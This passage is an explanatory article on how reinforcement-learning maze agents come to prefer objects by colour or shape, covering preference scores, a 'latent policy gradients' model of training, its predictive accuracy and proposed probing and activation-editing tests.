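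The original backgrounds contain more of some colours than others, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, roughly half preferred each. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

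This supports the explanation but leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both colour and shape. Agents trained on a red line are harder to explain. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in the red grid, so these agents should have preferred it to a red gem. Instead they split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not say why.

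They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. Someone who had trained only that agent could not have known how unusual it was.

### 298 agents and 276 choices

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. Their agents move through random 8 × 8 mazes, where each square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. An agent receives 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 points for each step that does not reach it. The goal appears in a random place, so agents cannot learn to head for a fixed location instead, as the mice did with the top-right corner.

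Each goal combines one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy a single colour grid, which should make them interchangeable. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

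Another 190 agents had a *distractor* in at least some of their training, a second object that brought no reward. The total was 298.

For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, which made over 8 million episodes in all. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

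### Turning choices into scores

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, such that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

Suppose an agent's scores are 2 for a ring, 1 for a plus and 0 for a diamond. A difference of 1 means that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object 73 per cent of the time, whether the choice is between the ring and the plus or the plus and the diamond. The ring and the diamond differ by 2, so the agent must choose the ring over the diamond 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose the ring over the plus, the plus over the diamond and the diamond over the ring. Reaching neither object is also an option, with a score fixed at 0, so a negative score means that the agent tends not to pursue the object.

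To check how well the scores describe the agents, the researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. Some of the errors may be due to chance, since an agent with no preference would produce a split of 55 to 45 or wider in more than a third of 100-episode tests.

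The agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training, so the reward didn't require such consistent preferences. But this consistency is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem, because an agent drawn to objects only by their resemblance to its training goal would also rank them consistently.

### Three patterns in the preferences

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. They looked for patterns in the 108 agents trained without distractors.

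Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but some colours outweighed some shapes. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, though the agents may have had trouble detecting black objects because the walls are also black. The yellow-line agents had seemed to favour colour, but they had a different network and different objects, so neither result is a general rule for maze agents.

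Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought a reward for 3 million steps. The researchers found the same pattern across all the two-stage agents when they compared those whose first goal had a given feature with those whose first goal had a different one.

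When both goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and blocked it from learning to value the new one as much. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This makes sense if the agent already pursues anything red, because it would then reach the red cross from the start of the second stage, and training would change it little. In some two-stage runs with a shared feature, the reward did not dip when the goal changed.

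Because of this blocking, the order of the two goals can matter when they share a feature. The researchers found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. Given the yellow-line results, another seed might have produced a different agent, so the individual examples are less reliable than the averages over many histories.

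### A small model of training

The researchers then built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences without using its network. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, the latent variables w, and simulates how training would change these numbers.

There are ten features in all, four colours and six shapes. The model describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The object's value is

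v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of fixed numbers that says how strongly each latent variable affects each feature. If the object is alone in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−v).

Simulated training increases

J = p + τh(p), with h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The first term rewards the agent for reaching its goal. The second term is the entropy, which is largest when p is 0.5, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The constant τ sets the weight of the entropy term.

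To find out how training changes w, we follow the effect of w on v, of v on p, and of p on J. The derivative of the entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), and (1 − p)/p equals e^−v, so

dJ/dp = 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p) = 1 − τv.

The other two derivatives are dp/dv = p(1 − p) and dv/dw = Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying all three gives

∇J = (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ.

The model adds this gradient to w 100 times in each training stage, and the second stage starts from the first stage's final values. The updates have no further effect once v reaches 1/τ. With a distractor, p also depends on the distractor's value, and the gradient gains a term that lowers that value.

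A change in w affects other objects too. Each update changes the value of an object φ′ by

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × φ′ · SSᵀφ.

The table SSᵀ therefore shows how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Brown and Young chose S, τ and the starting value of w to make the model's predictions fit the agents' choices as closely as possible. These 57 fitted numbers are the same for all 298 agents.

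### One update and its consequences

In the fitted model, τ is 0.698 and every latent variable starts at −0.372. This gives red a value of −1.11 and the cross −0.27, so a red cross starts at −1.38, and the agent reaches it with probability 0.20. The first update has a multiplier of

(1 + 0.698 × 1.38) × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 0.315.

In the fitted table SSᵀ, the red-red entry is 4.52, the cross-cross entry is 8.88, and the red-cross entry is −0.41. Red therefore gains 0.315 × (4.52 − 0.41) = 1.29, and the cross gains 0.315 × (8.88 − 0.41) = 2.67. The cross gains about twice as much from the same training, which is how the model represents a dominant feature.

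The red cross now has a value of 2.58. This is above the resting point of 1/0.698 = 1.43, so the next updates bring it back down. At 1.43, the agent reaches the red cross with probability 0.81.

Repeating the calculation for two stages reproduces the other two patterns. These are the values that the fitted model gives once each stage has settled:

| Feature | Untrained | Red cross only | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross |
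|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.11 | −0.19 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Cross | −0.27 | 1.63 | −0.71 | 0.28 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | −0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The diamond keeps nearly all its value through the second stage. The cross ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63 because red already supplies much of the value required for a red cross. The model predicts that this agent will choose a red diamond over a red cross 61 per cent of the time, even though the red cross was its latest goal.

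Brown and Young point out the resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns only from rewards it did not expect. If a light already predicts food, the animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

The data can determine how much more an agent values red than blue, or a cross than a diamond, but not how much it values red by itself. Every object has one colour and one shape, so adding 1 to every colour's value and subtracting 1 from every shape's value would leave every prediction unchanged.

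### How well it predicts

The researchers measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes (first object, second object, neither). They compared the full model with four variants and with a guess of one third for each outcome. The last three columns show results for agents that the researchers did not use to fit the model.

| Model | All agents | Held-out histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
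|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| All stages at once, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Extra terms for pairs of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| One third for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

No model that adds a colour value to a shape value could get below 0.125 on all the agents, even with separate values fitted to each agent's own choices. The full model therefore makes almost nine tenths of the improvement over guessing that such a model could make. It also predicts two-stage agents fairly well after being fitted only to single-stage ones, which is the best evidence that it captures something about training rather than just summarising the data.

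The model predicts the more popular object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This falls to 79.0 per cent if we leave out episodes where the agent reached neither object, probably because doing so adds pairs in which the agent seldom reached either one. The lower figure seems fairer to compare with the 89.73 per cent for scores fitted directly to each agent.

The variant that ignores the order of training does almost as well as the full model, except in the test on two-stage agents. The variant that uses only the last stage does much worse, so an agent's earlier goals clearly matter. An ordinary regression on the features that appeared in training, with no simulated learning, would be a useful further baseline. If it did as well as the full model, the full model's accuracy would be weak evidence for its account of how preferences form.

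### Whether prediction amounts to explanation

If a goal is a target that predicts an agent's behaviour, the preference scores come close to describing the agent's goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that this definition does not settle what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and an experimenter could always draw finer distinctions between possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property.

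Brown and Young's tests partly answer this objection by separating red from cross and measuring how much each contributes, but they can do this only for the features the researchers chose to vary. The yellow-line agents show the risk of missing an important variable. "Colour or shape" was a sensible description of their choice, but what mattered most seems to have been which colour grid an agent relied on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered this through further behavioural tests, which didn't require examining the network's internals but did depend on someone thinking of the right variable.

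Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's past behaviour can sometimes rule out certain choices in a new setting, but often does not determine which one the agent will make. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two internal models of the disease fit everything observed in training but favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a blood-pressure drug, so watching the AI in its original setting cannot reveal which treatment it will choose for them. Similarly, success on 276 pairs of objects does not guarantee success in mazes with three objects or unfamiliar walls.

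Latent policy gradients explain how an agent's preferences formed, including why the agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross has little preference for crosses. They also predict what a different training history would have produced. They don't explain how the network carries out the preference, and the ten latent variables might not correspond to anything inside it.

### Looking for the latent variables inside the network

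In the case of the blocked cross, the agent may never have learned to detect crosses, or it may detect them and not act on them. Either would give the cross a low value in the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue for combining behavioural tests with probes because an agent can fail at a task when it lacks a skill, even if it has the goal. They decoded where a language model placed itself and its target in a grid, so that they could judge its moves against both its own picture of the grid and the real one. A probe for crosses in Brown and Young's agents would show whether the shape information is still present in the network's last shared layer, whose 512 activations feed both the policy and the value function.

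A probe for an object's value would be less conclusive. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the values of possible moves from language models navigating a 5 × 5 grid. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Edits based on how activations naturally change as a move becomes more valuable shifted the models' choices more reliably, especially in later layers.

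A test of the latent variables must therefore change activations and measure the effect on the policy rather than the value function, which may have a different target. Researchers could show an agent the same mazes with a red object and with a blue one, then average the blue-minus-red difference in activations over many mazes and shapes. Adding this difference to the activations while the agent approaches a red cross should make the network treat the cross as blue. Because the difference covers the whole layer, the test would not assume that each feature has its own channel, which was not true of the agent that collects keys.

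The fitted model predicts that changing red to blue will lower the value of a cross by about 0.9 in the agent trained only on the red cross, but by about 2.2 in the agent trained on the red diamond first. Showing the agents an actual blue cross would test these predictions without the edit. If the edit matched the model's predictions across many of the 298 agents, and random edits of the same size did not, the difference between red and blue in the model would correspond to something the policy uses. If real blue crosses gave the predicted result but the edit did not, the network might combine colour and shape in a way that the model's simple addition does not capture, or the averaged direction might have missed the part of the colour signal that the policy uses.
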